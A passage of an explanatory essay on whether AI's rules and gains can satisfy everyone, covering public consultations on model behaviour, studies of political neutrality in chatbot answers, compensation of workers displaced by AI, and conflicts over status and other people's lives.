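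The consultation also had little effect that users could notice. People who chatted with both the model trained on the public's list and the other model found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. About half of the ideas on the two lists were the same anyway. The model trained on the public's list did show less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, including age, religion and disability.

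### What OpenAI asked, and what it turned down

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared public opinion with the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each looked at 5 to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might differ. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their choices, without being asked to read the Model Spec. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all of them could read English.

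OpenAI then had one of its own models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers by how well they followed the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. People and the model disagreed mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure probably makes the Spec look a little better than it is. If it counts pairs of answers, random guessing would score 50%. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model had learned from human preferences in training, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec.

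OpenAI adopted some of the changes that participants seemed to want, postponed others and rejected others. *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of the work by the AI consultancy OwnYourAI, gives examples. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or candidate. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI had already meant to allow but postponed until it had better safeguards.

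The refusal over tailored political content shows a weakness in asking people about one conversation at a time. Suppose a campaign volunteer asks for a leaflet that will appeal to an undecided voter on her street, a nurse. The request seems harmless by itself, and a participant might reasonably rank the helpful answer first. The same participant might be alarmed by ten million such leaflets, each written to work on one reader's particular worries. OpenAI acknowledges that its study asked for individual preferences on specific prompts and did not ask people to weigh the wider social effects. Participants who lost on this question might therefore change their minds if they considered the policy as a whole, but nobody asked them to, and OpenAI didn't check its final proposals with participants either.

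The company expects that no single set of AI behaviours will ever suit everyone, so it offers people personal settings.

### Reasons that conflict

A ranking shows which answer a person prefers but not why. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) reports the reasons OpenAI's participants gave. For each prompt, participants rated six criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and they could add their own. After cleaning, the data covered 986 prompts with about 15 criteria each.

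In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how he can avoid hiring them without being sued. Some participants wanted the AI to state a clear moral objection, while others wanted it to stay neutral and not scold him. Another prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny, the marriage of one man to several women, in rural Senegal. Under one criterion the AI should leave out religious commentary, and under another it should explain the Islamic context, so no answer can meet both.

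Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter list for each prompt, with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria. For the manager, the list includes warning him about the legal penalties, challenging the stereotype and pointing out how women in leadership can benefit a business. It leaves out both the moral objection and the neutral tone. The team admits that these short lists often reflect the dominant views among the participants.

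The researchers then tested how well the criteria predicted what people like in a new study, where 982 people ranked three answers to each prompt. When the criteria gave two answers different scores, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. But the scores put about 75% of pairs in the same order as the participants' average ranking.

Some of this difference is noise. All three answers were versions of the one that earlier participants had liked best, so people were often choosing between similar answers, and a careless or indifferent rater lowers the first figure more than the second. But averaging also hides real disagreement, so a developer who checks a chatbot only against the average could believe that it suits people much better than it does. Hitzig and colleagues describe some of the views behind the criteria as irreconcilable, and say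 that any single score is then a particular compromise.

### Whether one answer can satisfy both sides

Political questions are a harder test because the people reading the answers disagree with one another. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which Andrew Hall, Justin Grimmer and Sean Westwood put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers to more than 10,000 Americans. The participants made 180,126 judgements, comparing answers head to head without knowing which model had written them (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025).

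On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought that nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, and Republicans thought the slant was stronger. Participants judged OpenAI's models the most slanted and Google's the least.

These figures count people who perceive a slant, whether or not they object to it. A Democrat may notice that an answer favours her side and be happy with it. The researchers learned more about objections by instructing the models to be neutral. A typical one-sided answer on the death penalty, from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba, called for abolition and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. A neutral answer from a Google model gave strong arguments for both sides and said that states remain divided. People found neutral answers less biased and of higher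 quality, and said they would be more likely to use the model that wrote them. The perceived slant fell most among Republicans.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked whether one answer can please both sides. They chose 20 issues on which Americans are divided over values, such as abortion, gun control and immigration. For each issue they took ten questions, some neutral and some angry, from posts on Reddit. They collected the ordinary answers of five AI models and had GPT 5.4 write three more, one for each side and a balanced one with a short paragraph for each side.

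The 7,434 participants, all in the United States, gave their own position on four issues and rated one AI answer on each, without knowing which model had produced it. They rated their agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response" on a scale from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree", in steps of 0.25. A score of 0.68 therefore means that the average rating was between neutral and "agree", not that 68% of people approved.

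| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Each side most liked an answer that argued its own case, but it liked a balanced answer only about 0.06 less. It liked the balanced answer about 0.21 more than one that argued the opponent's case. If you didn't know whether the AI would agree with you, the balanced answer would be an easy choice.

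The averages also don't show how few readers strongly disliked the balanced answers. Stray and colleagues found that readers gave an average score of 0.25 or less over seven questions to 14% of one-sided answers, 7% of ordinary answers and 4% of balanced ones, the kind that did best. For balanced answers, 42% of readers gave a score of 0.75 or more, and the rest, slightly over half, neither liked nor disliked them strongly.

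### What balance costs

Stray and colleagues define neutrality as "maximum equal approval". In an earlier version of the idea, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), a neutral answer is one that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their view, with the same percentage approving on each side. Stray and colleagues make this precise by first discarding every answer that could be replaced by one that pleases one side more and the other no less. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier, from which they choose the one with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides.

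The first step matters because equality alone is easy to achieve. Grok's ordinary answers scored 0.60 with one side and 0.61 with the other, but the balanced answers pleased both sides more. The balanced answer was on the frontier for 85% of the issues and best by this definition for 60%.

The definition has an awkward consequence when one side is much harder to please. Suppose the frontier has only two answers, with invented scores. The first gets 0.9 from one side and 0.4 from the other, and the second gets 0.5 and 0.45. The definition picks the second, which lowers one side's score by 0.4 to raise the other's by 0.05. Choosing the answer that is best for the less satisfied side gives the same result. People who disapprove of nearly everything would have a lot of influence over what everybody else reads, like the small group that hates every ordinary answer under max-min training. Nothing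 so extreme happened in the study, where other ways of measuring balance produced similar results.

On some issues, approval fell a lot when the answer was balanced instead of favoring the reader's side. It fell by 26% among conservatives on abortion and by 14% among liberals on cutting police budgets. The balanced answers gave each side one paragraph on these issues too. Stray and colleagues found that readers disapproved of including the other side at all. "There is no place for school vouchers, period," wrote one participant, who denied that there were two sides to consider.

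No single answer can satisfy both this reader, who thinks an AI does wrong by printing the argument for vouchers, and a supporter of vouchers who wants to see it. Hall suggests that companies could offer models with different political views, so that no company dictates values to everyone. That would give most people an answer they like, though he worries that they would hear only what they already believe. The opponent of vouchers may well still object to what her neighbour's AI tells him, as Prude objected to what Lewd read.

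Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, because what counts as neutral is subjective and because training data, algorithms and users all introduce bias. Hall points out that a neutral answer can favour the status quo, and he thinks that facts and principles must sometimes outweigh perceptions of slant. Stray and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty by choosing disputes about values. They asked whether people favour a carbon tax, for example, and not whether the climate is changing. An AI that sought equal approval from both sides on that factual question might have to give half its answer to a false claim.

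### How the question changes the result

An AI's measured political slant depends partly on how long its answers can be. A Washington Post test limited answers to 30 words. When the LessWrong post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias* repeated the test without that limit, the share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments fell to 62%. It fell to 34% when the author also removed the other instructions, such as one to write at a ninth-grade level. An AI can hardly explain both sides of a dispute in 30 words, so a reader who sees only the short answer may object to a bias that a longer answer would not have shown. Stray and colleagues found that approval also depends on the tone of the question, and was lower when the AI answered an angry or loaded question than a neutral one on the same issue.

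People can disagree only about the options they are shown. If four answers all come from similar models and differ only in wording, a ranking will reveal little about what the participants value. People consulted about bland options may agree simply because they have nothing to dispute. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* recommends generating answers that differ, and uses this method to collect 233,319 comparisons from people in five countries. It reports that training methods then learn people's differing preferences much better.

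What people hear about an AI also affects how they respond to it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), researchers warned Republicans that chatbots' training data included a lot of left-leaning material from mainstream media and universities, and warned Democrats that it included a lot of right-leaning material from cable news and X. People who believe a chatbot is biased are less persuaded by it. This can happen without any change to the chatbot, so a rumour could make people trust an AI less overnight.

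The samples have limits too. The participants in Anthropic's consultation and in both large studies of political answers were all Americans. OpenAI's 1,000 participants lived in 19 countries, but they could all read English, and a group that small cannot represent the world. A rule that 96% of each group in the United States supports might divide people in Senegal, who might also have said more about polygyny.

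### Approval and benefit

All these studies measure what people think of an AI's rules or answers, not whether the AI made them better or worse off. The opponent of vouchers objected, but reading two paragraphs about schools probably did her no harm. A consultation would also miss what the student loses by never hearing about the Pell Grant, unless somebody on the panel happened to know about the grant.

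Praise has the same gap, because readers can approve of an answer that harms them. After reading an answer about the minimum wage, one of Stray and colleagues' participants wrote approvingly, "I didn't think of it that way before. It can hurt people as well." If the answer was right about whom a higher minimum wage hurts, the AI taught this reader something useful. If it was wrong, and the reader is a low-paid worker who now votes against a rise that would have helped her, the AI has cost her money.

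## Whether the gains can be shared so that nobody is worse off

People who profit from an AI can sometimes compensate workers who lose money because of it. In the example of Ana, Ben, Chen and Dee, under AI with market shares, Ana loses three units of welfare and Dee loses two compared with a world without AI, while Ben gains 10 and Chen gains 30. If Chen then gives four units to Ana and three to Dee, Ana and Dee each end up one unit better off than without AI, Ben keeps his gain of 10, and Chen is still 23 units ahead.

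| Person | No AI | Market shares | After Chen's payments | Change from no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 7 | 11 | +1 |
| Ben | 2 | 12 | 12 | +10 |
| Chen | 30 | 60 | 53 | +23 |
| Dee | 10 | 8 | 11 | +1 |
| Total | 52 | 87 | 87 | +35 |

All four are now better off than they would be without AI, and Chen keeps more than three quarters of his gain. On these figures, an AI policy doesn't have to leave anyone worse off than they would be without AI. But the figures are invented, and nothing in the example makes Chen pay.

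### Being able to pay and paying

Market shares are a Pareto improvement on the no-AI world only if Chen makes the payments. Economists often use a weaker standard, the compensation test, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, even if they never do. Market shares pass even if Chen keeps everything, because he and Ben together gain 40 units while Ana and Dee lose only five. Governments reason in a similar way when they build a road because its total benefits exceed its total costs.

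The test is a good way to find out whether there are gains to share. But passing it does not compensate Ana, who still has 7 units instead of 10. A switch from the shared-gains policy to market shares also passes, because Chen gains 36 units and the other three lose only 12 in total.

Hicks thought that if a society adopted many changes that passed the test, almost everyone would gain in the long run, since different people would lose each time. This may well be true of roads, but it is less plausible for AI if the same people keep losing, as when a translator loses work to AI, retrains as a bookkeeper, and then loses that work to AI too.

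In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky found that a change and its reversal can both pass the test. Suppose Ana has two loaves of bread and Ben has one jug of milk. An AI then takes over the farm and turns some wheat fields into pasture, so that Ana has one loaf and Ben has two jugs. Both would much rather have some of each than more of one alone.

- **Bringing in the AI:** Ben wins and Ana loses. He could give her nine tenths of a jug. She would prefer a loaf and most of a jug to two loaves, and he would still have more milk than before, so the change passes.
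- **Getting rid of the AI:** Ana wins and Ben loses. She could give him nine tenths of a loaf. He would prefer a jug and most of a loaf to two jugs, and she would still have more than one loaf, so this change passes too.

The contradiction arises because the test compares one situation as it stands with every possible way of sharing out the other. Scitovsky proposed counting a change as an improvement only if it passes the test and the change back fails. Neither change on the farm meets his standard. But if Ben actually hands over the milk, both of them are better off than they were without the AI.

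This reversal can't happen in the four-person example, because people there can transfer welfare one for one, so the policy with the larger total always passes. Real AI policies change which goods exist and in what amounts, so the reversal could occur.

### What the payments depend on

Whoever sets the payments must know what each person has lost. If half of a country's translators lose one unit each and half lose five, the average loss is three. A payment of four units each would exceed the average loss but leave half of them a unit worse off. Paying each of them five would fully compensate everyone, but it would cost two thirds more than their total loss. Asking people how much they have lost may not help, because anyone who expects compensation has a reason to exaggerate.

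The payments also must not destroy too much of the wealth they are meant to share. Taxes can discourage work and investment, and collecting them costs money. In the example, Ana and Dee need only five units and Chen has gained 30, so all three can come out ahead as long as more than a sixth of what he pays reaches the two women. If he had gained only six units, more than five sixths would have to reach them.

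Someone must also be able to make Chen pay, which may be hard if he lives in a different country from Ana or spends part of his gain lobbying against the tax. And money must be able to make up for the loss, though Dee might say it can't make up for hers.

### Growth that dwarfs the losses

Some writers expect AI to create so much wealth that people would have little left to fight over. Yudkowsky's "requirement of normative political feasibility" is that the shared gain must dwarf anyone's stake in the questions still open, and meeting it would take wealth on something like that scale. He allowed that those questions could also be harmless if their answers were unpredictable enough, presumably because people have less reason to fight when they can't tell whom the answer will favour.

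Yudkowsky's requirement is far stricter than a rule against creating losers. After Chen's payments everyone gains, but Ana and Dee gain only one unit each, while Chen's outcome differs by 36 units between market shares and shared gains. To meet the requirement, an AI would have to raise everyone's welfare by hundreds or thousands of units.

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks growth on this scale is realistic. In a 2018 talk he called outcomes in which all parties see very large gains "Paretotopia". His article *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* sets out the argument with two parties who each start with half of the world's resources. It uses logarithmic utility, which means that doubling a person's resources adds the same amount to her welfare however rich she is.

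The table applies this rule to two rates of growth. It shows how much a party's welfare changes, where each tenfold increase in its resources adds one unit.

| Party's share of the new total | Resources grow by 50% | Resources grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.52 | 2.30 |
| 50% | 0.18 | 3.00 |
| 90% | 0.43 | 3.26 |

Two parties might each start with half of all resources. If the total then grows by 50% and one party takes 90% of it, the other ends up with less than a third of what it had. If the total grows 1,000-fold and is split the same way, the party with a tenth still has 200 times as much as before.

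Drexler argues that growth on this scale also makes it unwise to try to take nearly everything, because doing so invites a conflict that the party might lose. Suppose a party starts with half of all resources, values each doubling of its resources equally, and ends up where it started if it tries and fails. With 50% growth, trying for 90% is better than accepting half if the chance of success is above about 41%. With 1,000-fold growth, the chance has to be above about 92%. If failure meant a ruinous war, the chance would have to be higher still.

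The weak point is that the difference between getting half and getting 90% is the same in both columns, apart from rounding. It looks small in the right-hand column only because both parties gain so much there. Drexler admits that logarithmic utility treats going from $100,000 to $200,000 as no better than going from $100 million to $200 million. He replies that people judge gains from their current position, and that most people on $100,000 would care much more about the first increase. This reply requires people to face the whole expansion as a single decision. If the growth came as a long series of 50% increases, they could quarrel again over each one.

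Drexler's two parties also start as equals, so each has good reason to fear the other. But Ana owns very little, and she can't threaten to strike once an AI can do her job. A 1,000-fold increase in total resources would leave her worse off if none of it reached her. Drexler's claim is more modest than the name Paretotopia suggests, since he says only that "(almost) no one" would be worse off. He also sets aside the deep disruption he thinks any technology this powerful would bring.

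Ample resources might also let people live with their disagreements. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives the example of two people who each want at least one apple. With two apples they have nothing to argue about, but with only one, conflict may be inevitable. He concludes that an AI can be aligned with human values without getting everyone to agree, as long as it has enough resources to find outcomes that satisfy each group. The capitalists and communists whom Yudkowsky's early critics worried about could perhaps each have a prosperous country. But two apples are enough in Sarma's example only because neither person minds how many the other has.

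### When innovation makes workers poorer

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz complain that their profession sets itself too easy a goal when it says only that technology can make everybody better off, without saying how. They start with an imaginary world in which people can insure themselves against new inventions before they know whether they will be workers or inventors. If a machine then replaced the workers, the insurance contract would require the inventors to pay them. On this view, taxing inventors to pay displaced workers gives the workers the insurance they would have bought if anybody had been able to sell it. Nobody can sell it, partly because it is hard to write a contract about a machine that no one has thought of yet. By the time people can describe the danger, it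 is likely enough to make the premiums expensive.

Without this insurance, workers' fortunes depend on how well redistribution works. If redistribution costs nothing and markets work well, an invention that raises output can always benefit everyone. Whether it does depends on laws and institutions, and Korinek and Stiglitz think it is rational for workers who expect to lose and receive no compensation to oppose the invention, as the Luddites did when they smashed textile machinery in England. If redistribution is costly, it may use up so much output that nobody can fully compensate the workers.

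When markets work badly, redistribution may not be enough even if it costs nothing. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when better farming methods made food prices collapse and farmers' incomes fall. Many farmers needed money to move to the cities, but their farms had lost their value and they couldn't borrow. They also stopped buying factory goods, so city workers suffered too. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest this as one interpretation of the Great Depression, though economists have many others.

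They expect that AI could probably benefit all the main groups if governments were willing to change patent law, competition policy and other institutions as well as taxes, but they can't rule out that it would make some groups poorer whatever governments did. They describe several ways to pay for the transfers:

- **Taxing what nobody can make more of.** In one of their models, machines can do all the work that people do, and firms can keep building more machines. In the long run the gains therefore go to whatever remains scarce, such as land. A tax on land doesn't reduce the amount of land, so it can pay for transfers to workers without shrinking output.
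- **Changing patents and taxing capital.** Shorter patents make inventions free to use sooner, which lowers prices for everyone, but they also weaken the incentive to invent. If the government can't simply transfer money from inventors to workers, it can combine a change in the length of patents with a tax on capital. This works as long as the tax doesn't reduce the supply of capital too much.
- **Taxing very large fortunes.** Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that Bill Gates would have invested or invented much less if he had known in advance that the government would take half of his returns above $10 billion.

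Korinek and Stiglitz concede that true Pareto improvements are very hard to find when every person is counted, since a new product can ruin a rival entrepreneur, so they recommend looking at broad groups, such as skilled and unskilled workers. That is sensible for a finance minister, but it leaves part of the objection to Friendly AI unanswered, because unskilled workers can gain as a group while thousands of them lose.

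### How high the taxes would have to be

A more recent model, from Jackson and Kanik's *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), gives a better idea of the taxes required. It sorts workers by their relation to AI instead of by skill. AI competes with some workers, such as translators and routine coders, and their wages fall. Others, such as machine learning engineers, are needed to build AI, and their wages rise faster than the economy grows. The wages of doctors, teachers and others whom AI helps but doesn't replace rise in line with the economy. Since total output grows, a tax on the engineers can compensate the translators and leave every group better off.

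The size of the tax depends on the goal. Suppose there is one translator and one engineer. The wages in this table are invented to show the pattern.

| Stage | Translator's wage | Engineer's wage | Tax on engineer to keep translator at 10 | Tax on engineer to keep translator's share at a third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 20 | 0% | 0% |
| Moderate AI | 6 | 30 | 13% | 20% |
| Advanced AI | 5 | 100 | 5% | 30% |

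A government that promises only to keep the translator from becoming poorer has to raise the tax at first, but can lower it as AI advances further, because the engineer's wage eventually grows much faster than the translator's loss. If the government promises that she will gain in the same proportion as the engineer, it has to keep raising the tax.

This result depends on people doing the same amount of work however heavily the government taxes them. Real engineers might retire early or move to a country with lower taxes. A real government would also find it hard to tax people according to how AI affects their work, since a single job can include both tasks that AI replaces and tasks that it helps with.

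According to Jackson and Kanik, if one company has a monopoly on AI, its profits are at first too small to compensate the workers it displaces, so the government would have to tax the engineers as well. Later, the profits grow large enough for a tax on them to cover all of the compensation.

Another approach is to tax automation itself. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes firms that automate more than is good even for them, because workers who lose their income also buy less. The proposed tax on each automated task is:

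```
tax = ℓ × (1 − 1/N)
```

Here ℓ is the loss that automating the task causes to all firms together, and N is the number of firms. With 10 firms and a loss of £100, the firm that automates the task bears only £10 of the loss, so it pays the other £90 in tax. Automation then stops at the level best for the firms as a group.

The tax slows job losses, but it compensates nobody unless the government gives the revenue to the workers who lose their jobs. The government would also need to know how much each firm has automated, although firms' records of AI purchases may make this easier. Generous payments might reduce workers' incentive to retrain, so *The AI Layoff Trap* favours temporary support followed by retraining.

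### Whether earlier losers were repaid

History gives some reason to doubt that the winners will compensate the losers. When machines replaced skilled textile workers in England, the Luddites broke the machines, and in 1812 Parliament made this a capital crime. Wages eventually rose for almost everyone, and Korinek and Stiglitz give some of the credit to public education, but the rise came too late to help a weaver who died poor in 1830.

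Since 1962 the US Trade Adjustment Assistance programme has offered retraining and income support to workers who lose their jobs because of imports, but in 2022 Congress let its authority to accept new groups of workers lapse. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that in the American areas most exposed to Chinese imports, government benefits rose by far less than incomes fell. American consumers as a whole may have gained more from cheap imports than these areas lost, in which case the trade passed the compensation test even though the losers were not fully compensated.

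Later generations shared the gains of the Industrial Revolution, but Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that this might not happen with AI. Factory owners had a reason to support public schools because they needed educated workers. Owners of sufficiently capable machines would not need such workers and could use their wealth to resist taxes. In the long run, Korinek and Stiglitz warn, the economy might grow enormously while superintelligent machines command so much of the world's scarce resources that ordinary people could not get enough to live on.

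### What payroll records show so far

If AI is already creating losers, they should start to appear in employment records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no sign of widespread job losses in data from the payroll company ADP on between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment in the sample rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

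Young workers did worse. After November 2022, employment among people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. That gap had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The young workers' losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks.

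Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this, and critics have offered other explanations. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, which rose steeply in 2022 and 2023. In a summary of their results, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. It also remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

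Other doubts are harder to dismiss. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Some of the trends also began before people widely used generative AI. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year, so any decline that began much earlier must have had another cause.

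Even if AI caused the whole gap, 19% would not be the share of young people who were left worse off. Some who missed out on a job in an exposed occupation may have found an equally good one elsewhere. Exposure alone is therefore a poor guide to who needs help. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, cites a 2026 study by Manning and Aguirre that looks separately at which groups are exposed and which could adapt if they lost their jobs.

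Compensation would be difficult because the gap came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from firms dismissing more of them. A scheme that repays people for jobs they have lost would not reach a graduate who was never hired. Unlike a dismissed worker, she has no old salary to show what she lost, and she may not know whether she was turned down because of AI, interest rates or a bad interview.

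### Promises to share

Several proposals would spread the gains without working out who lost what. In 2020, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise to give away part of any profits that reached a substantial share of the world's output. The promise should be easy to make now, since few companies expect to earn that much. But it would do little for the first people to lose out, because AI can put translators out of work long before any company earns a windfall.

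A company may also change its mind about how to share its gains. In 2019 OpenAI capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the earliest ones, and said that anything above the cap would go to its non-profit parent. In a 2025 restructuring, it removed the cap and gave the non-profit about a quarter of the company instead. That stake may be worth more than the old promise, but OpenAI was able to change its terms just as the sums involved were becoming large.

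Leaders of AI companies have also said that governments should tax them more. Jackson and Kanik quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expects "taxes on people like me" and perhaps on AI companies in particular. In 2026 OpenAI called for governments to rely more on capital taxes, and its suggestions included higher taxes on the largest capital gains and on lasting returns from AI. These statements weaken the assumption that people like Chen will always resist. But a company that supports a tax in general can still lobby against the bill that would introduce it.

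*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) discusses a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody. A basic income is expensive and might reduce productivity and the amount people work, but some version may become necessary if machines do nearly all jobs. In one variant, governments or companies set up a fund that invests in AI companies and shares the returns among the population. Alaska has done something similar with oil, paying its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982.

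Paying everyone the same amount avoids having to identify the losers. Suppose that under market shares a tax takes 16 units from Chen, and each of the four people, including him, receives four. Ana then has 11 units, Ben 16, Chen 48 and Dee 12, so all of them are better off than without AI. This costs Chen 12 units after counting the four he receives, compared with seven when he paid only Ana and Dee. Equal payments would also reach the graduate who was never hired.

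Equal payments to everyone are much less likely to make up for large losses than small ones. A payment of $10,000 a year would more than cover a small wage cut, but a radiologist whose income fell from $400,000 to $100,000 would still be $290,000 a year worse off. Raising everyone's payment to cover her loss would cost the United States about $100 trillion a year, several times what its economy now produces. At present, a government that wanted no losers would therefore have to find people like her and pay them separately, and many voters would object to giving the largest sums to people who had been rich.

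If the economy grew as much as Drexler imagines, a government could afford to pay everyone $300,000 a year, and even the radiologist would have more money than before. With ordinary growth, sharing the gains could probably still leave most workers better off, but it is unlikely to repay everyone. The people least likely to be repaid are those who cannot prove that AI cost them anything and those whose losses are too large for voters to want to repay.

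## Conflicts that greater wealth does not settle

If a government paid everyone $300,000 a year, the radiologist could afford her old life again. But if she valued her salary partly because few people earned as much, a payment to everyone wouldn't restore everything she lost. Greater wealth also can't satisfy a man who wants his neighbours to pray, or satisfy both the people who want superintelligence and the people who want a world without it.

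### Rank

In 1976 the economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional goods" for things that are worth more to one person when others have less of them. Some are forms of esteem, such as being the best singer in the village. Others are scarce things that people win by outbidding or outscoring each other, such as the only house overlooking a bay or one of 1,000 places at a famous university. An AI could build excellent houses and teach everyone calculus, but it couldn't place every applicant in the top 1,000.

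Suppose we rank n people from 1 at the top to n at the bottom. If we write the ranks in order and then again underneath in reverse, each of the n columns adds up to n + 1. The two rows together add up to n(n + 1), so one row adds up to half of that:

```
1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1) / 2
```

The ranks of four people always add up to 10. If Ana rises from fourth place to second, the people who were second and third each drop one place. Ties don't change the total, because two people who share second and third place each count as 2.5. Any policy that raises one person's rank therefore lowers someone else's.

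In an early online argument about Friendly AI, a critic argued that a machine could, with difficulty, serve people who want things for what they are, but could not serve people who want others to think them better than the rest. If it gives everyone a Rolls-Royce, nobody stands out by owning one. It can't remove the desire for status either, because a Friendly AI is supposed to serve human values, not replace them.

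The critic is right that no AI could give everyone more status. But it doesn't follow that someone must end up worse off, because people value other things too. Suppose each person's welfare follows this invented formula:

```
welfare = ln(consumption) + 2 × (share of people ranked below)
```

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so each doubling of consumption adds about 0.69 units. If a surgeon who ranks above 90% of people loses her position to an AI and ends up above only 10%, she loses 2 × 0.8, or 1.6 units. To make up for that, her consumption would have to grow by a factor of e^1.6, or about five. Even someone who fell from the top to the bottom would lose no more than 2 units, and consuming about 7.4 times as much would make up for it. If everyone's consumption grew 1,000-fold, as in Drexler's example, each person would gain 6.9 units, far more than anyone could lose in rank.

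Under this formula, even people who lose the contest for status would rather compete in the richer world. A defender of Friendly AI might add that a middle-class person today probably lives better than a king did 4,000 years ago, despite her lower status.

The formula assumes that consumption is good in itself. If people cared only about how their consumption compared with the average, growth that everyone shared equally would not make them better off. Drexler's party with a tenth of the resources would have 200 times as much as before but only a fifth of the average, so it would lose 1.6 units, the same as the surgeon.

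Some evidence suggests that many people care a great deal about how they compare with others. In 1998 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published a survey that asked people at Harvard's school of public health whether they would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with the same prices in both cases. About half preferred the smaller income. Respondents cared much less about having more holiday than others. These were hypothetical choices by an unusual group, and they are compatible with the formula. A person who fits the formula would give up half her income to rise above another 35% of people, but enough growth would still make up for any loss of rank.

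### More ladders to climb

People can also compete in more than one ranking. The philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), thought that a society could best avoid large differences in self-esteem if its members disagreed about which abilities matter. Suppose three neighbours each excel at something different. The table shows what share of the other two each neighbour beats.

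| Neighbour | Chess | Singing | Gardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irena | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Joe | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Kim | 50% | 0% | 100% |

If each person gives 80% of the weight to their best activity and 10% to each of the others, all three score 85% by their own standards. If they all give chess the 80%, Irena still scores 85%, but Kim scores 50% and Joe only 15%. The average is always 50% when everyone uses the same weights, because the average within each activity is 50%, so the extra status in the first case comes entirely from their disagreement about what matters.

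Sceptics answer that people also compare the rankings with one another. The best player of an online game may suspect that the world's 100th-best tennis player has higher status than he does, and he might trade places if he could. If most people agree on which rankings matter more, they again give them the same weights, and one person's gain is again another's loss. The player could stop comparing himself with tennis players by avoiding everyone who admires them, but that would cut him off from much of society.

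How far the sceptics are right depends on whose opinion people care about. Most of us see friends and colleagues far more often than we see tennis champions, so a gardener they respect may be quite content. But rankings may only be able to multiply so far, since being first among three people is probably less satisfying than being first among 3,000.

AI could also undermine the small rankings in which people now do well. Nozick imagines a man in an isolated village who sinks 15 basketball shots out of 150 when everyone else sinks one. He thinks he is very good until Jerry West, a professional star, comes along. Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in history, lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016. When he retired three years later, he said that even if he became number one, there was an entity that nobody could defeat. Other professionals have kept playing, apparently because they rank themselves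 only against people.

An AI could avoid lowering anyone's rank by making everyone richer while keeping them in their present order, but then nobody at the bottom would ever rise. A person born into a despised group might reasonably prefer a society in which some people fall in rank.

### Wishes about other people's lives

Elias wants everyone in his town to worship as he does. An AI tutor teaches his neighbours about other religions and science, and many of them stop attending services. Elias is now rich, like everyone else, but no payment makes up for his neighbours' loss of faith, and he might take an offer of money as an insult.

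His wish is an external preference, like Greg's hatred of Ana and Dee's opposition to machine minds. More wealth can make conflicts like these worse. Poor people have few ways to live that would shock their neighbours, but rich people with powerful AI could redesign their bodies, copy their minds or raise children in ways nobody has tried.

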